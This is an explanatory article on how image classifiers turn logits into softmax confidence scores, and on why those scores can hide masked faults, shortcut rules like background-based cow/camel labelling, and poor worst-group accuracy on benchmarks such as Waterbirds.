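# Adversarial examples and masked faults in image classifiers: why a confident output can hide errors

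## How does an image classifier arrive at a label and a score?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It also returns a number for each label on the list, and people commonly read the largest number as the program's confidence. The label and the numbers can look normal even when something is wrong. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has chosen or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. A masked fault is a defect in the classifier, or in the machine that runs it, that leaves the label unchanged on the pictures examined. How much the label and the numbers can hide these problems depends on how the classifier computes them, and the last steps of that computation are short enough to follow by hand.

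Much of the research uses two public collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. The standard version of ImageNet holds more than a million larger pictures in 1,000 classes, many of which look alike.

### From pixels to logits

A CIFAR-10 picture reaches the classifier as 3,072 numbers, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and treats the total as evidence for one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the classifier computes ten such sums, using 10 × 3,072 weights. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this works poorly: the classifier learns a single template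 per class, and stretching the picture into one long list destroys its spatial structure.

Neural networks stack many sums of this kind. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a weighted sum plus a bias, passed through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. Without the activation function, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum.

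A convolutional network, the standard design for pictures during the 2010s, begins with small filters. In an example from Li and colleagues' lecture, a filter covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in all three colours. It multiplies the patch's 75 values by 75 weights, adds a bias and outputs one number. It then slides along and repeats the calculation. Since a 5-pixel window fits at 28 positions along each 32-pixel side of the image, the result is a 28 × 28 map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Six filters produce six maps and need only 456 adjustable numbers. A second layer of ten filters takes those six maps as input and produces ten maps of 24 × 24. First-layer filters often come to respond to edges and contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Pooling layers shrink the maps along the way, for instance by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block.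 The home page of Stanford CS231n, the course that includes the lecture, runs a complete CIFAR-10 classifier of this type with 17 layers and about 7,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Since 2021, transformers, which split the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, have largely replaced convolutional networks. The difference hardly matters here, because both end with a layer that computes one raw number per class, called a logit. No activation function follows, so a logit can be negative or very large, and it has no natural unit. The label is the class with the largest logit.

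### From logits to softmax values

Raw logits are awkward to read, and classifiers usually convert them with the softmax formula, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a picture. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the label is "cat" and a display would show 84% confidence. Because the exponential function is increasing, softmax never changes the order of the classes, and the largest logit is enough to determine the label.

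Now add 100 to every logit, which gives 104, 102 and 101. Each exponential grows by the same factor, e¹⁰⁰, and the factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The softmax values are again 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Only differences between logits count. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* puts this in terms of odds: the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax values. Cat leads dog by 2, and e² is about 7.4, so cat comes out 7.4 times as probable as dog. (The word "logit" comes from these log-odds.)

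Programmers depend on this cancellation. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) explain in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* that exponentials in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic overflow once the input passes about 88.7, so a program that exponentiated the logits directly would fail on 104. Software commonly subtracts the largest logit first and works with 0, −2 and −3. This doesn't change the scores, but the overall level of the logits, 4 in one case and 104 in the other, can't be recovered from them.

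Doubling the original logits to 8, 4 and 2, however, raises the top softmax value from 0.844 to 0.980 without changing the label or the ranking. Practitioners control this scaling by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Doubling the logits corresponds to a temperature of one half. A displayed confidence therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the label.

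### What training rewards

The weights come from training on labelled pictures. For each picture, the training program computes a loss, which measures how bad the output was, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class. If the example picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.170. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.170, and if it shows a truck, 3.170, so confident mistakes produce much larger losses. For the cat picture, a training step pushes the cat logit up with a strength of 0.156 (1 − 0.844) and the dog and truck logits down with strengths of 0.114 and 0.042.

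The loss can keep falling after the predicted label is correct: doubling the logits cuts the cat picture's loss from 0.170 to 0.021 without changing the label. *Softmax Regression* explains that if some set of weights in its one-layer classifier labels every training picture correctly, scaling those weights up without limit drives the loss towards zero and the softmax values towards 0 and 1. However, across many blurry photos that are each 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, the average loss is lowest when the softmax values are exactly 0.6 and 0.4. But a training set typically gives each photo only one label, so a network large enough to fit every label can lower its loss by pushing the softmax values towards 0 and 1. The formula compares only the softmax values with the label, so the loss doesn't depend on how the network reached its logits.

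### The standard scores

To warn of possible errors, we need a single number for each picture. A score is any such number that is computed from the classifier's outputs and read as a sign of certainty. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives formulas for most of the common scores. The table shows five scores for the example's original logits, for those logits with 100 added to each, and for those logits doubled.

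| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 104, 102, 101 | Logits 8, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax value | largest $p_k$ | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.980 |
| Margin | largest $z_k$ minus second largest | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.107 |
| Largest logit | largest $z_k$ | 4 | 104 | 8 |
| Energy | $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 4.170 | 104.170 | 8.021 |

Unlike the other measures, entropy is lower when the classifier is more confident. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10 for three classes, when all are equal, so an alarm uses its negative. The margin in the table uses only the outputs, but *Softmax Regression* uses "margin" for the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which requires knowing the correct class.

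The energy score comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines energy with a minus sign, following a convention from physics, but applies its detection threshold to the negative energy, which is the log-sum-exp in the table, so higher means more certain. The log-sum-exp behaves like a smoothed version of the largest logit. Blanchard and colleagues prove that it always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus the logarithm of the number of classes, here between 4 and 5.10.

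The first row can be calculated from the last two, because the logarithm of the top softmax value equals the largest logit minus the energy. In the example, this is 4 − 4.170 = −0.170. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which both terms contain.

The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, can help distinguish pictures that receive nearly the same softmax score. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs for an ordinary test picture and a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The top softmax values are 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies, with the sign used here, are 11.19 and 7.11. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives a different reason for looking at raw logits. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, and a picture of a dog may produce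 a logit of 10 for each of two similar breeds. The top softmax value is then at most about 0.5, even though the largest logit is still 10. The low softmax value looks like doubt about the whole picture, when only the breed is in doubt.

The theoretical argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues reason that training with cross-entropy raises the log-sum-exp on pictures like those in the training set. But cross-entropy depends only on the softmax values, so adding 100 to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss alone cannot determine the overall level of the logits. Finding out whether that level carries information in a given network requires measurement.

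### From a score to an alarm

An operator can turn the score into an alarm by picking a threshold, accepting every answer whose score reaches it and flagging the rest, perhaps for a person to check. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures and gets 50 wrong, and the alarm flags 35 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. It catches 70% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct answers. The operator accepts the other 870 answers, of which 15 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% among all answers to 1.7% among accepted ones. Those 15 are silent misclassifications, meaning wrong labels whose scores reach the threshold. A higher threshold would catch some of them but flag more correct answers.

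The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and researchers who compare scores often prefer to avoid making it. One way is to fix the share of ordinary pictures that must pass. Liu and colleagues set that share at 95% and count how many out-of-distribution pictures (pictures unlike the training data) also pass. The other way is to summarize performance over all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which established the top softmax value as the baseline score, explains the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two wrong ones score 0.80 and 0.60. The correct answer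 has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A purely random score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. On the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier, which mislabelled 5% of the test pictures, the top softmax value reached an AUROC of 93%, even though it averaged 80% on wrong answers.

As Cattelan and Silva point out, AUROC does not measure the classifier's own accuracy, so a poor classifier can have a high AUROC. It also gives little information about performance at any particular threshold. When Liu and colleagues replaced top softmax with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of house-number photographs wrongly accepted fell from 48.5% to 35.6%, but the AUROC on the same photographs also fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%. Energy would be the better choice at that threshold despite its lower AUROC.

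Temperature can change the AUROC of top softmax because it can change the order of the scores, which is all AUROC depends on. Suppose one picture's largest logit is 2 above the next one, and another picture's largest logit is 3 above each of the next three, with all other logits low enough to ignore. Top softmax ranks the first picture higher, 0.881 against 0.870. Halving the temperature doubles all the logits and reverses the order, 0.982 against 0.993. Temperature does not affect the AUROC of the margin or the largest logit, because rescaling multiplies every picture's value by the same factor and so preserves the order.

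No single score works best in every case. If softmax values were the true probabilities of the classes, top softmax would be the best possible score for deciding which answers to accept, a result that Cattelan and Silva trace to work by Chow in 1970. However, a trained network's softmax values are not guaranteed to be true probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compared scores on a different task, detecting out-of-distribution pictures rather than wrong answers on ordinary ones. Top softmax and the largest logit performed almost equally on CIFAR-10 (AUROC of 90.1% and 90.2%), but the largest logit did clearly better on Places365, a large collection of scenes (85.8% against 76.0%). The best score also depends on the network design. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), top softmax did best on one convolutional network, ResNet-50d, energy on another,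 MobileNetV3, and the largest logit on a Swin Transformer. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy formula of 2020, but first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes receive larger logits than others on ordinary pictures regardless of the evidence in the particular picture.

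## What is a masked fault, and what counts as a fault in a learned model?

An alarm that monitors a classifier's scores can detect a fault only if the fault changes those scores, and many faults don't. Similarly, an ordinary program can run defective code and still return the right answer. Software testers have worked out how this happens, and most of their explanation also applies to classifiers. Deciding what counts as a fault is harder, because nobody writes down the rule that a classifier is supposed to learn.

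### How a defective program returns the right answer

A defect causes a visible failure only if the program runs the defective code, the code produces a wrong internal value, and that value changes the output. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) call these conditions reachability, infection and propagation in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*. Testers call it coincidental correctness when a program runs its defective code but still produces the right output.

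The paper's example is a short program that should return the median of three numbers x, y and z, but one line assigns y to the result instead of x. With the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the program runs that line and returns 1, although the median is 2. With 3, 3 and 5, it runs the same line but returns the right result because x and y are both 3. This is weak coincidental correctness, in which the program reaches the defect but produces no wrong value. In strong coincidental correctness, a wrong value arises but disappears before the output. For example, a larger program might use the median only to report whether it exceeds 10. With the inputs 2, 1 and 3, it would use 1 instead of 2 and still correctly report "no".

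Wrong values can disappear because many operations lose information. Abou Assi and colleagues describe Voas and Miller's measure of this loss, which divides the number of possible inputs to an operation by the number of possible outputs. If a variable can be any whole number from 1 to 5, its remainder after division by 3 has three possible values, so the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67. If the variable should be 1 but is wrongly 4, the remainder is still 1. A test such as "is it at least 3?" has only two possible results, so the ratio rises to 2.5 and a wrong value has more opportunities to disappear.

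To find out how common this is, Abou Assi and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of 395 real defects from six Java libraries, each with its repair and a suite of tests. For nearly every defect, they added one check that recorded whether a test reached the defect and another that recorded whether the program's state was wrong immediately afterwards. Across all the suites, 930 tests failed. Another 56,274 reached the defect without producing a wrong state, and 35,466 produced a wrong state but still passed. In total, a defect corrupted the program's state in 36,396 test runs, of which only 2.6% failed.

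One library, Closure, supplied most of the tests and lowers this figure. In the other five libraries, about 12% of the corrupted runs failed, because strong coincidental correctness was 7.2 times as common as failure, compared with 38.1 times for all six. Among tests that entered the method containing the defect, the share with strong coincidental correctness was almost the same with Closure (30%) as without it (31%). These figures may understate the problem, because the collection contains only defects that somebody noticed and repaired.

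Masking was more common in tests that ran large parts of a program than in tests of a few methods, although the trend was not very strong. Wrong values that disappeared had usually passed through more of the program, including more conditions, divisions and remainder operations, than those that caused failures. In a smaller experiment with nine defective versions of two programs, the wrong values disappeared only after the faulty function had finished, so a test of that function alone could have caught them.

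Coincidental correctness makes a program look more reliable than it is, and an unrelated change to the code can later expose the defect. Coincidental correctness also distorts the results of debugging tools. Tarantula, a formula that rates lines of code by how closely running them is associated with failure, gives the faulty line in the median program a suspicion score of 0.833. Without the test that ran the line and passed by luck, the line would score 1.0, the maximum.

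### The same chain in a classifier

In a classifier, the fault may be a wrongly learned rule or a damaged weight. The internal error is a wrong value in one of the layers, and the visible failure is a misclassification. Running the classifier usually activates the fault. A convolutional filter runs at every position of every picture, so a faulty weight in it changes the filter's output unless the weight multiplies a zero.

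Propagation is far less certain, because ReLU, pooling and softmax all lose information. Choosing the label then discards everything except which logit is largest, which on CIFAR-10 reduces any list of ten logits to one of ten labels. Comparing only labels is therefore like testing a whole program by checking only its final "yes" or "no".

A masked fault that changes neither the labels nor the scores is masked at the scores too, so an alarm that uses only the scores can't detect it. If the fault changes the scores but not the labels, an alarm might detect it, although the operator may not know what the scores should have been. A fault that changes a label from right to wrong is no longer masked, but the score may still reach the threshold. This is a silent misclassification, because an operator who relies on the score can't see the error, though someone who knows the correct label can.

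An example with two measurements shows all of these cases. A classifier has to tell cows from camels. The shape s is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The intended rule computes the log-odds for "cow" as 5s and ignores the background. Training has instead produced the rule s + 4b. With only two classes, softmax turns log-odds of z into a probability for "cow" of

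$$p_{\text{cow}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The table adds a cow in front of a white wall, which is neither grass nor sand, so b is 0.

| Picture | s | b | Intended rule, 5s | Faulty rule, s + 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | 5: cow, 99.3% | 5: cow, 99.3% |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −5: camel, 99.3% | −5: camel, 99.3% |
| Cow, white wall | +1 | 0 | 5: cow, 99.3% | 1: cow, 73.1% |
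| Cow on sand | +1 | −1 | 5: cow, 99.3% | −3: camel, 95.3% |

For the cow on grass, the shape contributes 1 to the log-odds instead of 5, and the background contributes 4 instead of 0. These internal errors of −4 and +4 cancel when added, which makes this a case of strong coincidental correctness. If the camel logit is always zero, so that the cow logit equals the log-odds, every standard score is the same in both models. The training loss for this picture is also the same, 0.0067, so training on cows on grass and camels on sand does not favor the intended rule.

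The white wall removes the background's contribution, so the score falls from 99.3% to 73.1%, but the label is still right. A sand background outweighs the shape, and the faulty model outputs "camel" at 95.3%.

Suppose the alarm accepts any answer with a score of at least 90%. It flags the cow by the wall, which the model labelled correctly, and accepts the cow on sand, which the model mislabelled. A threshold of 97% would flag both pictures. But an operator who has tested the model only on cows on grass and camels on sand has seen only correct answers, all with scores of 99.3%. Both thresholds accept those answers, so the tests give the operator no reason to choose the higher one.

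### Two meanings of "masked"

Researchers who study hardware faults usually run a classifier on an image without a fault, then run it on the same image with a fault, such as a flipped bit, and compare the two outputs. They sort the results into similar categories but don't all use "masked" for the same ones. *HarDNN* (2020) applies the word to any injected error that leaves the top label unchanged, even if the scores change.

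*Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) and *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) use a stricter definition, in which a fault is masked only if the output, including the probabilities, matches the fault-free run. If the probabilities change but the label doesn't, they class the result as "safe" silent data corruption, and *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls it "tolerable". Silent data corruption is altered output from a program that doesn't crash or report an error, so even a correct label with a slightly different score qualifies. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) similarly separates faults that make no difference to the output, faults that change the logits but not the label, and faults that change the label. It attributes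 the first outcome to the model's redundancy or to later steps such as rounding and activation functions.

If a hardware fault had lowered the score of the cow by the wall, *HarDNN* would count that fault as masked, but the stricter works would not. The looser meaning suits a user who sees only labels. The difference matters more for an alarm, which can detect only changes in the scores. Below, "masked" therefore has the looser meaning, and "masked at the scores too" has the stricter one.

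Both meanings require something to compare the output with, which for a flipped bit is the undamaged model. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* remarks that a learned model can be regarded as its own specification, derived from data, and comparing the output with the fault-free run treats the model this way. Under that comparison, a flip that corrects a wrong label counts as corrupting it. For example, in the usual 32-bit format for numbers, flipping one particular bit of the weight 4 in the faulty rule makes the weight so small that the background no longer matters. The undamaged model mislabels the cow on sand, but the damaged model computes s alone and labels it correctly, at 73.1%. *HarDNN* uses the dataset's labels to decide whether an injected error has caused a misclassification, so it would not count this flip as causing one.

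When a model learns the wrong rule, there is no correct copy of the model to compare it with. We can compare s + 4b with 5s only because the example gives the intended rule, and for a real classifier, usually no one has written that rule down.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that "error", "fault" and "failure" have no consistent meanings across standards. In the standard she follows, an error can be a person's mistake, and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. In the testers' chain, the error is the wrong value, which comes after the fault. "Internal error" avoids the confusion because it can only mean the wrong value inside the model.

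### Faults without defective code

A common definition of a bug in machine learning, from the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), is any imperfection that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". The imperfection may be in the data, the training program or the underlying software framework, so a model can be faulty even when its code is correct.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) also observe, in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, that a network can work incorrectly even when the code that builds it is free of bugs, because someone set a training parameter badly or chose an unrepresentative training set. To find out which faults occur in practice, they analysed 1,059 documents from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has 92 types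 of fault in five groups: the structure of the model, the shape and format of its inputs, training (the largest group), the use of graphics processors, and calls to the framework. In a survey of 21 other developers, 13 of the 15 fault categories were each familiar to at least half of the respondents.

The faults found in the documents differed from those raised in the interviews. Arrays of the wrong shape appeared in 21 documents and came up 5 times in interviews. Too little training data never appeared in the documents but came up 14 times in interviews, and wrong training labels appeared in one document and came up 12 times in interviews. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers can't usually solve a training problem by asking on a forum. Visibility probably matters too, because an array of the wrong shape often stops the program with an error message, while a program that trains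 on wrong labels can run to the end and produce a classifier that seems to work. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and called this "a silent bug", because the program ran anyway.

Researchers still use the taxonomy. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigns faults to its categories by comparing the faulty code with the repaired code, so in practice the fault is whatever the repair changed. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists faults such as a "suboptimal number of epochs", meaning too many or too few training passes through the data. "Suboptimal" implies only that a better setting exists. By this standard, the cow and camel model has a fault in its training data, since adding images of cows on sand and camels on grass would repair it. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*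 (2021) counts the learned rule itself as the fault, for example when a network uses the sky to tell castles from palaces.

### Does a wrong answer prove a fault?

*Machine Learning in Production* contrasts a classifier with a function that returns the day after a given date. Calendar rules determine every correct answer, so a single wrong date is a bug, and nobody would accept a function that was right for 99% of dates. People use machine learning to decide from an image whether a patient has cancer because they can't write down comparable rules, and they expect some mistakes. The textbook therefore advises against the term "model bug" and recommends asking how well a model fits its purpose.

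*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) makes the narrower point that a misclassification need not imply a bug, because no network guarantees full accuracy. On the blurry photos of shirts and T-shirts, a classifier that gives exactly the true probabilities labels every photo "shirt" and is wrong on 40% of them, yet no other classifier could do better from the same pictures. A faulty rule can also give a correct answer, as with the cow on grass, so whether a classifier labels a single picture correctly doesn't show whether it has a fault.

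Hashemifar and colleagues list other signs of a fault, such as neurons that stay inactive, weights that never change and a loss that doesn't fall. These signs can reveal a failed training run, but the cow and camel model may show none of them. It reaches the same low loss on its training pictures as the intended model.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, keep the word "bug" but tolerate bugs as long as their proportion stays within a set statistical limit. They call each misclassified input a bug, so 500 misclassified photos of cows on sand are 500 bugs, although in the testers' chain they are 500 failures caused by one fault. They note that many similar bugs surround each one, so finding another adds little, and they therefore want testing to improve the model as well as find errors. Of the 30 testing papers they examined, 21 did not improve the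 model's correctness, robustness or ability to generalize.

### What each view has to specify

On the statistical view, a specification consists of a population of pictures and a tolerated error rate. Suppose the requirement is 97% accuracy on photos from a farming region, where 20 of 1,000 pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The faulty model gets those 20 wrong and everything else right, so it passes with 98%. At the edge of a desert, 300 of 1,000 pictures might show these combinations, and the same model would fail with 70%. On this view, the model is acceptable for one use and unacceptable for the other, and a single misclassified cow on sand isn't enough to establish a fault.

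People who call the learned rule a fault need a different specification, one that states which features may decide the label, such as "changing the background must not change the label." This specification doesn't mention an error rate, and two pictures are enough to show a violation. For example, a model violates it by labeling a cow on grass "cow" and the same cow on sand "camel". Testers need pairs of pictures that differ only in the background, but they don't need the intended rule.

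But this requirement is too strict, because the background can be useful evidence. Suppose an animal is too far away for its shape to be visible, so that s is 0. The intended rule gives each class 50%, even if nearly all animals on sand in that region are camels. The rule 5s + 3b gives "camel" a probability of 95.3%, which may be about right. For a clearly visible cow on sand, it gives "cow" log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88.1%. This rule meets a weaker requirement, that the background must never reverse the label of a clearly visible animal, but s + 4b does not. Both rules are faulty if the score must ignore the background altogether. The training loss doesn't determine which requirement to use, so a person has to choose.

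The statistical view doesn't distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones. A model that makes 20 scattered mistakes can have the same accuracy as a model that fails on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Khlaaf makes a related distinction between hardware parts, which fail at random and at measurable rates, and software, whose failures are systematic and disappear only when someone changes the design. The cow and camel model fails systematically because it gives the same wrong answer for every clearly visible cow on sand.

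A separate limit for each kind of picture would close much of this gap. If the requirement allows at most 5% errors on cows on sand, a model that just meets it would get three randomly chosen pictures of cows on sand all wrong only once in 8,000 tests. Three failures out of three would then be strong evidence of a fault on either view. But the developer has to think of cows on sand in advance to set the limit or collect the pictures.

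## How can a classifier learn the wrong rule and still pass its tests?

Developers usually test a classifier on pictures that they set aside before training. They split one collection at random, so the test pictures are new to the classifier but have the same mix of objects and backgrounds as the training pictures. Such a test catches a network that has merely memorized its training pictures, but it can easily miss a shortcut. A shortcut is a learned rule based on a feature that appears with the class in the data but doesn't define it, like the grass in the cow and camel example.

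### Why more pictures of the same kind don't help

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses simple pictures of stars and moons to explain the problem. In both the training and test pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars, and the two tend to appear in different places. At least three rules therefore pass the test: going by shape, counting white pixels, and going by location. People go by shape, but a simple network trained on these pictures learned to go by location. More test pictures of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the rules would agree on those too. Pictures in which the sizes vary at random would expose a rule that counts pixels.

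Real collections usually contain some exceptions, so the rules don't agree completely. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the pictures show a bird on its usual background, water or land. The other 5% show a bird on the opposite background. A test set of 1,000 pictures then has 950 usual pairings and 50 exceptions.

| Classifier | Accuracy on 950 usual pairings | Accuracy on 50 exceptions | Average accuracy |
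|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Relies partly on the background | 99% | 60% | 97.05% |
| Ignores the background | 97% | 97% | 97.0% |

The second classifier gets 20 of the 50 exceptions wrong and the third gets only one or two wrong, but their average accuracies are practically the same. The exceptions are a twentieth of the test, so raising accuracy on them from 60% to 90% adds only 1.5 points to the average. In a test of this size, chance alone often moves a measured accuracy of 97% by half a point.

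### Accuracy in the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark with this structure by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group the classifier handles worst. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), exceptions, in which the bird and background don't match, make up 5% of the training pictures. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

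Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, both with ordinary training, which lowers the average loss, and with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization). Group DRO lowers the loss of the group with the highest loss, so it requires a group label for every training picture. They also limited how closely the network could fit the training pictures, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early.

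| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A developer who compared only the average accuracy of the two networks whose training stopped early would choose the one that misclassifies 93% of its worst group. Training accuracy would not have exposed the problem in the ordinary network in the first row either, because that network labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. If waterbirds on land were its worst group, a 40% error rate on them would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because they make up only 1.2% of the pictures.

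Even networks of the same design can have the same average accuracy but different worst-group accuracy. *A^2* (2026) lists another ResNet-50 with ordinary training and the same average of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy is 72.6%.

### Has the gap closed in large pretrained models?

Many current classifiers use vision-language models, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures with captions. Such a model can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short description of each class and choosing the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification.

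Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both models on Waterbirds. CLIP averaged 74.5%, with 51.3% in its worst group, and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4%, with 50.9%. Their test used four groups of equal size, so the averages can't be compared with the 97.3% above, but the worst-group figures can. Neither model had trained on Waterbirds, so the benchmark's 95% pairing can't explain the gap. Pairings in web pictures probably explain some of it, though "waterbird" may also be an awkward category for a model that learned from captions.

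Some other results are much better. In *A^2*, a larger version of CLIP reached 87.5% on average and 69.2% in the worst group. A large version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, reached 98.0% on average and 94.9% in the worst group when given only the centre of each picture. However, the birds in Waterbirds tend to be in the centre, so the crop removes much of the misleading background. A small version of DINOv2 reached 78.7% in the worst group with central crops but only 32.4% with random ones.

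Researchers can also remove the background's influence inside the model. Zaazou and Thomas found that the list of numbers CLIP computes for a scene is close to the sum of one list for the object and one for the background. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting lists, which largely cancelled out the differences between backgrounds. They then trained the model to produce this average whatever background the object had. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose above 90%, even when the final classifier's training pictures contained no exceptions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background components without retraining CLIP raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. These gains suggest the models already had usable information about the birds. But in both cases the researchers knew beforehand that the background was the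 problem.

Without such a repair, a larger model isn't reliably better. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models on UrbanCars, a benchmark of urban and country types of car. Each picture has two misleading features, an urban or country background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%, the second of which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

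Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points, so the effect of size looks more erratic than consistently harmful. Across all the models, size correlated clearly with accuracy when the background and the second object both matched the car (0.52), but only weakly when both conflicted with it (0.16).

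They argue that training data quality matters more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. But the models in the two sets also differ in design, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Models trained on DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%.

Methods that deal with the background directly have therefore nearly closed the gap on Waterbirds, but pretrained models in general have not. Sarridis and colleagues tested no proprietary models and none with more than 3.6 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the gap remains in the largest systems.

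The background may also affect which answers an alarm flags. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports that vision-language models set to abstain on low-margin pictures do so more often for some groups than for others.

### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

To measure worst-group accuracy, someone has to name the misleading feature and sort the pictures by it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for unintended rules without first naming a feature. They asked how few pixels a classifier needs to remain confident.

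The method starts with a whole picture and a classifier's label for it. It tries masking each pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, and permanently masks the one whose masking lowers the classifier's confidence in the label least. It then repeats this with the remaining pixels. The pixels masked last are the ones that best support the label. A sufficient subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold when all the others are masked.

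On CIFAR-10 pictures that three convolutional networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset covered less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept only the best 5% of pixels in every test picture. A ResNet-18 network labelled 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the whole pictures. All three networks were, on average, 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the reduced pictures than on the whole ones. A network trained to resist adversarial examples also made confident decisions from sparse subsets.

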